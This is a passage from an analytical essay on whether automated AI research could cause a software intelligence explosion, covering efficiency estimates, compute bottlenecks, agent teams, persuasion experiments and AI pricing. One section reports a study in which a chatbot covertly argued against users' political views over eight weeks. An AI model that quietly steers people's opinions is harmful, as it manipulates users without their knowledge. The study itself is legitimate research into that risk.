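Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and automation, because an explosion in the model requires both to improve fast enough. The efficiency estimate combines four measurements of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to the cost of running downloadable models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three measurements of training. The four measurements together suggest that efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months. Staff numbers at leading AI companies double about every 9.7 months, so the estimated efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

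The figure is close to 1, and it depends on how Tadepalli weighted the measurements. One of the training measurements covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and by that measurement efficiency rises just 9% a year. If Tadepalli had left it out and split its weight between the other two, the efficiency return would have been about 1.24.

For automation, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. To convert longer horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli uses the distribution of working hours across METR's tasks, which implies that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If research tasks substitute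 for one another about as well as tasks do in an existing model of AI automation ($\sigma = 0.61$), the capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate looks well above 1, but it is based on little data. Only 15 of the tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, unlike much real research. If Tadepalli had fitted the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour, the capability return would have been about 1.4. If, in addition, work on one research task couldn't make up for missing work on another, the return would have been about 0.5.

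Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a random combination of plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37%, and only the efficiency return was in 7%. Efficiency progress made the most difference to whether an explosion occurred. There was an explosion in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was fastest, and in none of the fifth where it was slowest.

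The 49% is the share of input combinations that pass the test when the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Different choices of range would change it. For example, leaving out the measurement of 9% a year would raise the share of simulations that pass the efficiency test from 56% to roughly two thirds. Every simulation also depends on the model's simplifications.

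### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues assign values to two of their three elasticities and calculate how large the third would have to be for progress to accelerate. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research input when *r* is 1. Progress therefore accelerates if a model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to reach this threshold.

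The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speed-up, but even if that was accurate, it is a gain of only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

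But 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the first 8 points made engineers only 1.3 times as fast, and the next 8 brought the total to four times, then the later points added about 15% each, which is right at the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues' spending formula provides another check on the figure. In the formula, the response of research to capability is $\gamma$, which compares better AI with more AI, multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that implies a $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.3 on this index. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company publishes this share, but they think it is still low. The estimate of $\gamma$ relies on a 2023 study, so it may be out of date.

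### How fast algorithms improve

Both calibrations depend on how fast AI algorithms are improving, and estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on this rate, including whether automated research would make progress accelerate. The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to five estimates they cite, assuming that research input triples every year.

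| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | *r* | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, newer estimate | 2.10 | 7% |

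A gain of 9% per point would be enough for progress to accelerate if algorithms improve 10-fold a year, but the gain would have to be more than four times as large if they improve 1.5-fold a year. The disagreement over this rate is therefore large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

Some of these estimates disagree because they measure different things. A company can improve a model through better fine-tuning, better data or a more efficient main training run, so an estimate that covers every stage should be higher. Estimates also depend on the size of the model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations, and could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reads their results as showing that only about 2.6-fold of this gain came from changes whose benefits don't depend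 on scale. If computing power were fixed, the historical rate of improvement might therefore overstate what researchers could achieve.

Better data could settle some of this, but there are few reliable figures for how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but prices are a poor substitute because they also reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run.

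OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI now does a substantial part of the research, staff numbers understate how fast research input is growing, and estimates of *r* that use them as the denominator are too high.

### More researchers, the same number of experiments

In the past, AI companies added researchers and computing together. A software intelligence explosion would multiply automated researchers while computing stayed fixed. Historical estimates are therefore a good guide only if more thinking can make up for having too little computing for experiments.

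Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how companies responded to changes in the price of computing relative to the cost of researchers. If companies use much more computing per researcher when it gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes, but if they keep the proportions about the same, they probably need both.

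Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power depends on how they measure computing power. When they used the total amount available for research, the estimate was 2.58, which suggests that extra researchers can readily make up for a shortage of computing power. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its leading models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing once experiments are the scarce input.

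The two measures can diverge because leading models keep getting bigger. If a company gets ten times as much computing power, but its leading model also takes ten times as much to train, it can run ten times as many small experiments but no more full-sized ones. Which measure is more relevant depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if most important innovations work much better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, small experiments could lead researchers to discard ideas that would have worked.

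Ho and Whitfill adjust their estimates of *r* using an elasticity of 1, which lies between these results. They estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending, so if computing stays fixed, only a third of the usual return remains. Their estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are below 1 too.

Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but they reduce *r* by only a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are close to full size, and that past progress can't have depended on running more of these because companies haven't been able to. If they had divided by three instead and kept their other steps, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2. Their argument is reasonable as an account of the past but less reassuring about the future, because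 if full-sized experiments matter most and their number stays fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share them.

### Changing the axes

In the earlier example, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% longer than the last. Efficiency rises from 1 to 2 in 6 months, and later from 8 to 16 in about 8 months. The curve gets steeper on an ordinary axis, because 8 units in 8 months is faster than 1 unit in 6. It gets flatter on a logarithmic axis, because every doubling has the same height but takes longer than the one before.

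The choice of scale can also change *r*. Suppose a chess program's rating rises from 3,400 to 3,434 in a year, while the computing it needs to play at a given standard halves and research input grows by 41%. Then *r* is about 0.03 if progress is measured by the rise in rating, but 2 if it is measured by the reduction in computing. Erdil and colleagues recommend a scale on which exponential growth in research eventually produces exponential growth in results.

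Measuring computing also makes sense for AI research because halving the computing a model needs doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, whereas a 1% higher score doesn't give the company 1% more researchers. The estimates of *r* based on efficiency therefore don't just reflect the choice of axes. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment is more open to that objection, because it has to convert greater capability into an equivalent number of extra copies.

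Cunningham and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the axes either, because the product of their three elasticities stays the same when the capability scale changes. With *r* at 1 and a gain of 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, well below the 1 needed for acceleration.

A chart of progress over time can't show whether *r* is above 1 on any axis, because it leaves out how much research the progress took. If efficiency has tripled every year, the line on a logarithmic chart is straight whether research input grew by half each year (*r* of about 2.7) or fivefold (*r* of about 0.7).

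## Experiments on better models, more copies and more computing

Historical data can't easily separate the effect of better AI from that of more AI, because companies were adding both at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one input and hold the others fixed, for example by giving two models the same job, running ten copies of a model instead of one, or letting a single copy run for longer. None of the models tested so far is superintelligent, so the results only cover returns up to the level of human experts and a little beyond it.

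### Choosing better experiments

If the number of experiments limits AI research, adding researchers may not help much, but a researcher with better judgement could learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same rules, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

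Claude Opus 5.5 used computing for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So if the human took 40 hours to reach a given score, the model would typically take about 17. The table compares successive versions of Opus with the best human attempt, which is set to 1 in both columns.

| Model | Efficiency with experimental computing | Final score |
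|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Across the leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The final score has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

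These trends are compatible. Suppose each doubling of experimental time raises the score by a fixed amount. Opus 5.5 is 2.7 times as efficient as Opus 4.8, which is equivalent to about one and a half extra doublings of time. Its final score is 0.13 higher, or about 0.09 per doubling. That figure is only illustrative because the scores are so uncertain, but it shows how a model can reach a given result much sooner and still finish only slightly ahead. A customer who wants the best possible answer to one problem would see falling returns to quality. An AI company that wants as many results as possible from a fixed number of chips would care more about efficiency, where returns haven't fallen.

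The return hasn't fallen relative to general ability either. Efficiency used to double with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but since December 2025 it has doubled with every 4.6 points. Each point now makes experimental computing go about 15% further. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that research productivity would need to rise by close to that much per point for progress to accelerate, but the 15% gain applies only to experiments that AI directs.

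Jaffe and Sherburn added the effect of better experiments to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself as long as $\gamma$, the return to better AI researchers, was above about 0.21, which is within Cunningham and colleagues' range of 0.15 to 0.3. If a third of research spending still went to people, $\gamma$ would have to be in the upper half of that range, and even that wouldn't be enough if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a skill measured on one chip improves just as fast in research that uses enormous clusters.

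It is also unclear whether the models could keep improving this way without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so perhaps tasks of this length don't require new ideas.

### Persuasion beyond the human range

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuasion. People and AI systems argued for British policy positions in text conversations, and the researchers measured how far the other person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral. Random members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, the best performers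 in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

The debaters had chosen the topics and had weeks to prepare. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

Most of the AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words and started almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. There may therefore be something like a human ceiling on how persuasive 50 words can be, but not on how persuasive a whole conversation can be, which is what a customer who hires the AI gets.

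AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to a children's charity isn't a clear case of that. But the result makes it hard to argue that AI can't be more persuasive than humans in general.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. Leading models therefore still differ in persuasiveness, but the experiments don't show how much a general improvement in ability would increase it.

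The setting can affect persuasion far more than the model does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 percentage points.

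The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but the subject still never came up for 40% of users. Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference between the covert arguments and the open conversation. On a scale that uses all three survey questions, the covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. Even if the entire covert effect came from the 60% of users who discussed basic income, their opinions moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, so passing remarks persuaded people much less than a conversation devoted to the topic. Making every remark twice as persuasive would still have changed opinion very little.

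### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use more copies is to have each one try the same problem independently and keep the best answer. This works only if somebody can recognise the best answer. The table shows two invented sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. In the first set, every problem is equally hard. In the second, the model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the problems and cannot solve the other half.

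| Share of problems solved after | 1 attempt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 10% chance | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| Half have a 20% chance, half have none | 10% | 18% | 30% | 42% | 49% | 50% |

In both rows, each extra attempt adds less than the one before. The gain from doubling the number of attempts rises at first, because most problems are still unsolved, and falls later. In the second row, the copies share the same blind spots, so more attempts can never solve more than half of the problems.

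Using different models can help with shared blind spots. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes work with Harvard researchers in which teams that mixed models did better than teams whose agents all ran the same one. Someone who rents ten copies of one model may therefore gain less than someone who rents a few copies each of several models.

Agents can also work together, but then they have to coordinate. Google tested 180 arrangements of agents and found that coordination didn't reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse, according to InfoQ's *Google Explores Scaling Principles for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports very large gains on tasks that split into parallel parts, but small gains or losses on tasks whose steps depend on one another. In examples from the same study given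 by Fortune (2025), a team did well at financial analysis, where one agent can look up revenue while another looks up forecasts, but single agents did better on many of the tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

Some teams of AI agents stop improving at a very small size. *Multi-Agent Systems Hit Diminishing Returns Past 4 Agents* (gentic news) describes a study in which teams built from a model with 3 billion parameters did best with four agents, and teams built from a model with 8 billion did best with two. Adding more agents lowered their scores on a mathematics test. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may be weak evidence about the best ones.

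Teams of stronger models have done much better. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of agents with no assigned roles that shared a folder where each could read what the others had tried. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, a team solved about as many problems as four times as many agents working alone, and the advantage grew with team size. In the first row of the table above, a fourfold advantage would let a team of eight do as well as 32 separate attempts.

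A constant fourfold advantage would only move a team further along the same curve, which would still flatten. But Park and colleagues also found a task that a team could solve reliably and no single agent could solve, so communication can also raise the limit on what agents can achieve. A team of four wrote a 1,957-byte program for recognising handwritten digits, smaller than the best from four agents working separately (3,160 bytes) and the best human solution (2,461 bytes).

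These results probably conflict less than they seem. On ARC-AGI-3, even the teams solved fewer than one problem in ten, so there was plenty of room to improve, and the agents could tell whether they were making progress. Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when computing is scarce or progress is hard to measure. When progress is hard to measure, a shared folder is less useful because it mostly holds work that nobody can evaluate.

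### Naam's case against large teams

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly help by solving many problems sooner, while their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless they got much better at dividing up the work. The paper continues the argument of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), which estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

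The choice of curve matters greatly at this scale. If the pace of research grows with the number of agents raised to the power 0.6, the exponent used in the earlier examples to allow for duplicated effort, then a billion agents are about 250,000 times as fast as one. If every tenfold increase in agents adds only as much as the first, going from one agent to a billion adds just nine times as much as going from one to ten. Naam finds that the gains in experiments are far smaller than those assumed in models that predict an intelligence explosion, though he says he would like more data.

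However, the experiments may not measure what the growth models describe, which is how fast research moves. They usually record the share of problems solved, which can't pass 100% however many agents take part. In the first row of the earlier table, 32 attempts solve 97% of the problems, so the curve flattens because few problems are left. A research group has more problems to work on, and if many of them are within reach of today's models, speed alone could produce a great deal of progress.

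Some evidence does support Naam. Tech Jack Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* reports on a test in which MoltBook, an online society of about 2 million AI agents, did no better at complex reasoning than a single leading model. But agents that merely share a website are a poor guide to what an organised team could do, and large teams had produced important mathematical results before Naam's essay appeared.

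Better training could also change these results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says that many agent teams rely on elaborate prompts and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead. One early example still fits Naam's view, because the gain was in speed. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained a model to divide work among other agents, which cut the waiting time by a factor of 4.5.

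The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, isn't sure how much Naam's argument matters while the underlying models keep improving. His doubt seems right about the return to quality, but it doesn't address Naam's point about the return to quantity. A software intelligence explosion needs both returns, because larger numbers of AI researchers would have to produce better models.

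### Paying for more thinking

A customer can also pay one agent to think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Claude Opus 5.0. At its normal maximum effort, the model could sit idle while an experiment ran. In the longer-thinking version, it had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often used the time to make numerical predictions of the results and to decide in advance when it would abandon an experiment.

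The longer-thinking version cost 53% more in total and used experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently. If that relationship held, each doubling of the cost would raise efficiency by about 70%, even as the gain per dollar fell. But there were only six tasks, and the 95% interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero.

The customer could also have waited about six weeks for new models, which at the recent pace would have brought the same 1.38-fold gain. Opus 5.5 without the extra thinking did about as well as the longer-thinking Opus 5.0, which cost 42% more.

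Better models seem to gain more from long runs. The chosen solution improved after the thirtieth hour of experiments in 21% of GPT-5's runs and 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. So a customer who saw little benefit from long runs with an older model should probably try them again with a better one.

Running for longer is also different from using more chips at once. Ten hours on one chip allow ten one-hour experiments, each designed after the previous result is known. Ten chips for one hour also allow ten experiments, but someone has to design them all at the start. Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the one-at-a-time case.

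The next table shows what Altman's logarithmic rule would mean for a customer. In this invented example, the AI solves 40% of problems when the customer spends $1 on each, and every doubling of spending adds 5 percentage points.

| Spending per problem | Share solved | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | |
| $2 | 45% | $20 |
| $4 | 50% | $40 |
| $8 | 55% | $80 |
| $16 | 60% | $160 |
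| $32 | 65% | $320 |

Each doubling of spending raises the share of problems solved by the same amount, so the cost of each additional solution doubles every time. If a solution is worth $100, the customer should stop at $8 per problem, because going to $16 would cost $160 for each extra solution. A customer who values a solution at $1,000 should go up to $64 and would solve 70% of the problems. An AI company that uses the answers in its own research might value them that highly, and it would then keep buying well beyond the point where ordinary customers stop.

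Cheaper computing also moves the stopping point. If the price falls tenfold, the first customer should go through six doublings instead of three. That customer would also solve 70% of the problems, while spending slightly less than before, at $6.40 per problem.

### Research without a clean score

Most of these experiments use tasks with quick, reliable scores. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the best human attempt to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The comparison with humans is unfair to the models, because the human experts could see their scores. Both models lost about half their efficiency or slightly more, which gives no sign that progress from one model to the next is slower on messier work. With only four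 tasks, though, the losses could be due to chance.

Some of the ceiling comes from randomness in the experiments themselves. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score before it ran. Guessing that the score would match the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Repeating experiments with different random starting points suggested that nobody could get the error below about 0.21. Models have closed half of that gap, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by about October 2030. After that, even a far better model could predict a single result only slightly more accurately, although it might still be much better at deciding which experiment to run.

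Choosing which problems are worth working on is harder to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark (August 2026) contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model must pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic looked for cases where people agree, but estimates that other human researchers would make the preferred choice only about 77% of the time. Agreement with people is also a useful measure only while people have better judgement than the models. If a future model picked a proposal that the researchers had wrongly dismissed, the benchmark would count its choice as a mistake.

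## What prices and demand for AI services show

Customers decide for themselves what counts as a good answer when they choose and pay for a model, whereas with a benchmark somebody has to decide that in advance. If customers had little use for further capability, they would stay with last year's models and keep the savings as prices fell.

### Old capability and the best available

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. In January 2025, scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

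Those prices are for a fixed level of ability, and the best models on sale haven't become cheaper in the same way. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It found that the price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. But companies usually kept a closed model (one that nobody else can download and run) at its launch price for as long as they sold it, and they often launched its successor at a similar price. Anthropic, for example, charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

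Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 price records into tiers and found that prices in the cheapest tier halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. The flagship result is weaker than it looks because Du's definition of a flagship included a price above $5 per million input tokens, so a top model that launched at $4 would have been left out instead of lowering the tier's average.

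Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) provide better evidence in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, which tracks hundreds of models on OpenRouter weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. The table shows their figures alongside the others.

| What the figure measures | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Epoch AI | down 92% |
| Price per token, allowing for capability, speed and other features | Zhang and colleagues | down 71% |
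| Price per token in the cheapest tier | Du | down 47% |
| Average price that buyers paid per token | Zhang and colleagues | down 17% |
| List prices of models already on sale, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | up 11% |

If buyers had kept choosing the same level of capability, the average price they paid would have fallen by about 71% a year. It fell by only 17%, so they used most of the improvement to get better models rather than to save money. A change in customers may explain part of this, because coding agents, which tend to use expensive models, came to dominate the platform's largest applications.

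The rise in the last row shows how subsidies can distort prices. The makers of two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched them at promotional prices and charged more once customers had adopted them. A low launch price may therefore reflect what a company will pay to win customers as well as what the service costs to run.

### When cheaper AI brings in more money

When the price of AI tokens halves, a customer's spending rises only if its use more than doubles. For example, a company that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million spends $1,000. At $5 per million, it would spend $750 on 150 million tokens or $1,250 on 250 million.

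The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly use responds to price. An elasticity of 1 means that use doubles when the price halves, so spending stays the same. The next table shows the effect of halving the price at several elasticities.

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | up 4% | down 48% |
| 0.55 | up 46% | down 27% |
| 1 | up 100% | none |
| 1.11 | up 116% | up 8% |
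| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The price elasticity of demand for AI services matters for the speed of AI progress because AI companies use revenue to buy computing. If the elasticity is below 1 and nothing else changes, every fall in price leaves them with less to spend.

The lowest figure in the table comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But cheaper models are usually weaker, so this comparison doesn't show how much more people would use a model if its own price fell. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $2 per million tokens and was among the most popular models, while IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost 4 cents and had few users.

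Demirer and colleagues tried to hold quality fixed by comparing the many companies that run the same downloadable models on their own computers and charge different prices for them. They estimated an elasticity of 1.08 this way, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between the sellers. When they ignored differences between models, they estimated 0.55.

These last figures probably overstate how much the whole market responds to lower prices. A company that cuts its price for a model gains customers from others selling the same model, but this switching doesn't add much to total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that in the short run, a general fall in price probably wouldn't raise total spending. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the response may not reflect customers' choices.

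Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model by comparing different models, and about 0.9 from occasions when a company changed its own list price. Neither figure fits well with companies maximising their current profit, because with an elasticity below 1, a company could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still take in more money. The researchers calculate that an elasticity between 1.4 and 1.9 would be consistent with companies' actual profit margins. The direct estimates may be too low, or companies may be holding prices down to gain customers.

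Over a longer period, demand on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion a week by October 2026, while the average price paid fell only modestly. Some of that growth came from customers giving AI longer jobs. Between March and October 2026, the tokens that coding agents used per request rose from 41,000 to 118,000. At the usual rate of decline, the price of a given capability would have roughly halved over those seven months. If cheaper capability had caused the whole increase in tokens per request, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.5, enough for spending to rise as prices fell. But models also became better at long jobs, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of lower prices.

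### What buyers would pay for a newer model

A leading model typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. This turnover alone can't show that each improvement is worth much, because when a new model launches at its predecessor's price, buyers pay nothing extra per token and would switch even if it were only slightly better.

How buyers trade capability against price is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' main estimate is that a model one standard deviation more capable than another attracts about 15 times as much use at the same price. The best models improve by about one standard deviation a year, so a model three months behind is about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. The researchers' estimates of price sensitivity imply that the older model would have to be 30% to 64% cheaper to attract as much use, so if it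 cost $10, the newer one could cost about $14 to $28.

That is a substantial premium for three months of progress, but it is an average for developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. The premium also varies widely between kinds of work.

| Use | Effect of one standard deviation of capability on a model's share | Weeks for a leading model's share to halve | Average capability of models in use, late 2025 |
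|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21-fold | 9 | 51 |
| Science | 6-fold | 15 | 47 |
| Translation | 6-fold | no decline | 32 |
| Trivia | 2-fold | 37 | 37 |

The first two columns come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last comes from Demirer and colleagues. Programmers quickly switch when a better model appears, but people who want a translation mostly don't. In late 2025, those translation users were paying an average of 17 cents per million input tokens. Across all uses, nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring below about 60 on the index Demirer and colleagues used, when the best models at the time scored a little over 70. Most work therefore didn't seem to need the best model, or at least not at its price.

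Returns to quality seem to be diminishing in some kinds of work but not yet in others. The effect of capability on a model's share may also have weakened over time. Before May 2025, one additional standard deviation of capability multiplied a model's share by about 24, and afterwards by about 13. Buyers may have begun to care less about further improvement. But traffic had also become concentrated on a few leading models of similar ability, and a standard deviation on a benchmark may not represent the same practical improvement in 2026 as in 2024.

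### Revenue and the value it leaves out

Figures that Epoch AI had compiled by November 2026, which Zhang and colleagues use, imply that revenue has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. Total spending on AI is less certain. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that US firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, a total of about $280 billion. The analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, put worldwide spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of spending, and the larger one is partly a forecast.

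Growth this fast would be unlikely if customers already had all the AI they wanted. But it reflects new customers, more use by existing ones and the appeal of better models, so it doesn't measure the return to quality alone. For example, a company could triple its revenue by signing up three times as many customers who all want the same service.

Revenue also leaves out the value customers get beyond what they pay, which can rise while sellers earn less. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a company improves its model, this value rises by more than rival companies' profits fall. The estimate depends on assumptions about how companies set prices, but if it is right, revenue understates the return to quality.

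Any one model earns money for its seller only briefly. Over its whole life, a typical closed model brings in only about 0.41 times its annualized revenue four weeks after launch. A model earning at a rate of $1 billion a year at that point would bring in about $410 million in total, and a 60% margin would leave roughly $250 million to cover its development. Models lose share mostly to newer models from other companies rather than to price cuts, which adds to the earlier argument about thin margins. However, much of what a company learns from building one model carries over to the next, and its lead over other developers shrinks by only 40% to 50% a year.

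### When a bigger model pays for itself

Whether a company should build a larger model depends on how much more customers would pay for better quality. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, represent demand with the equation

$$p = \omega f(q) - \delta t$$

Here $p$ is the price per token, $q$ is the model's quality and $t$ is the number of tokens sold. The constant $\omega$ measures how strongly quality raises the price, and $\delta$ measures how far the price must fall to sell more tokens. The function $f$ describes whether buyers value further quality less:

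$$f(q) = \frac{1 - q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

with $f(q) = \ln q$ when $\gamma$ is 0.

In this formula, each potential customer has a minimum standard of quality. A law firm might ignore an AI that gets one citation in twenty wrong, but pay for one that gets one in a thousand wrong. If $\gamma$ is −1, these standards are evenly spread, so each extra unit of quality brings in as many new customers as the last. If $\gamma$ is 0, each doubling of quality brings in as many new customers as the last doubling. If $\gamma$ is above 0, customers with high standards are rarer still, and demand approaches a ceiling. The table gives the value of $f$, which is proportional to the highest price anyone would pay.

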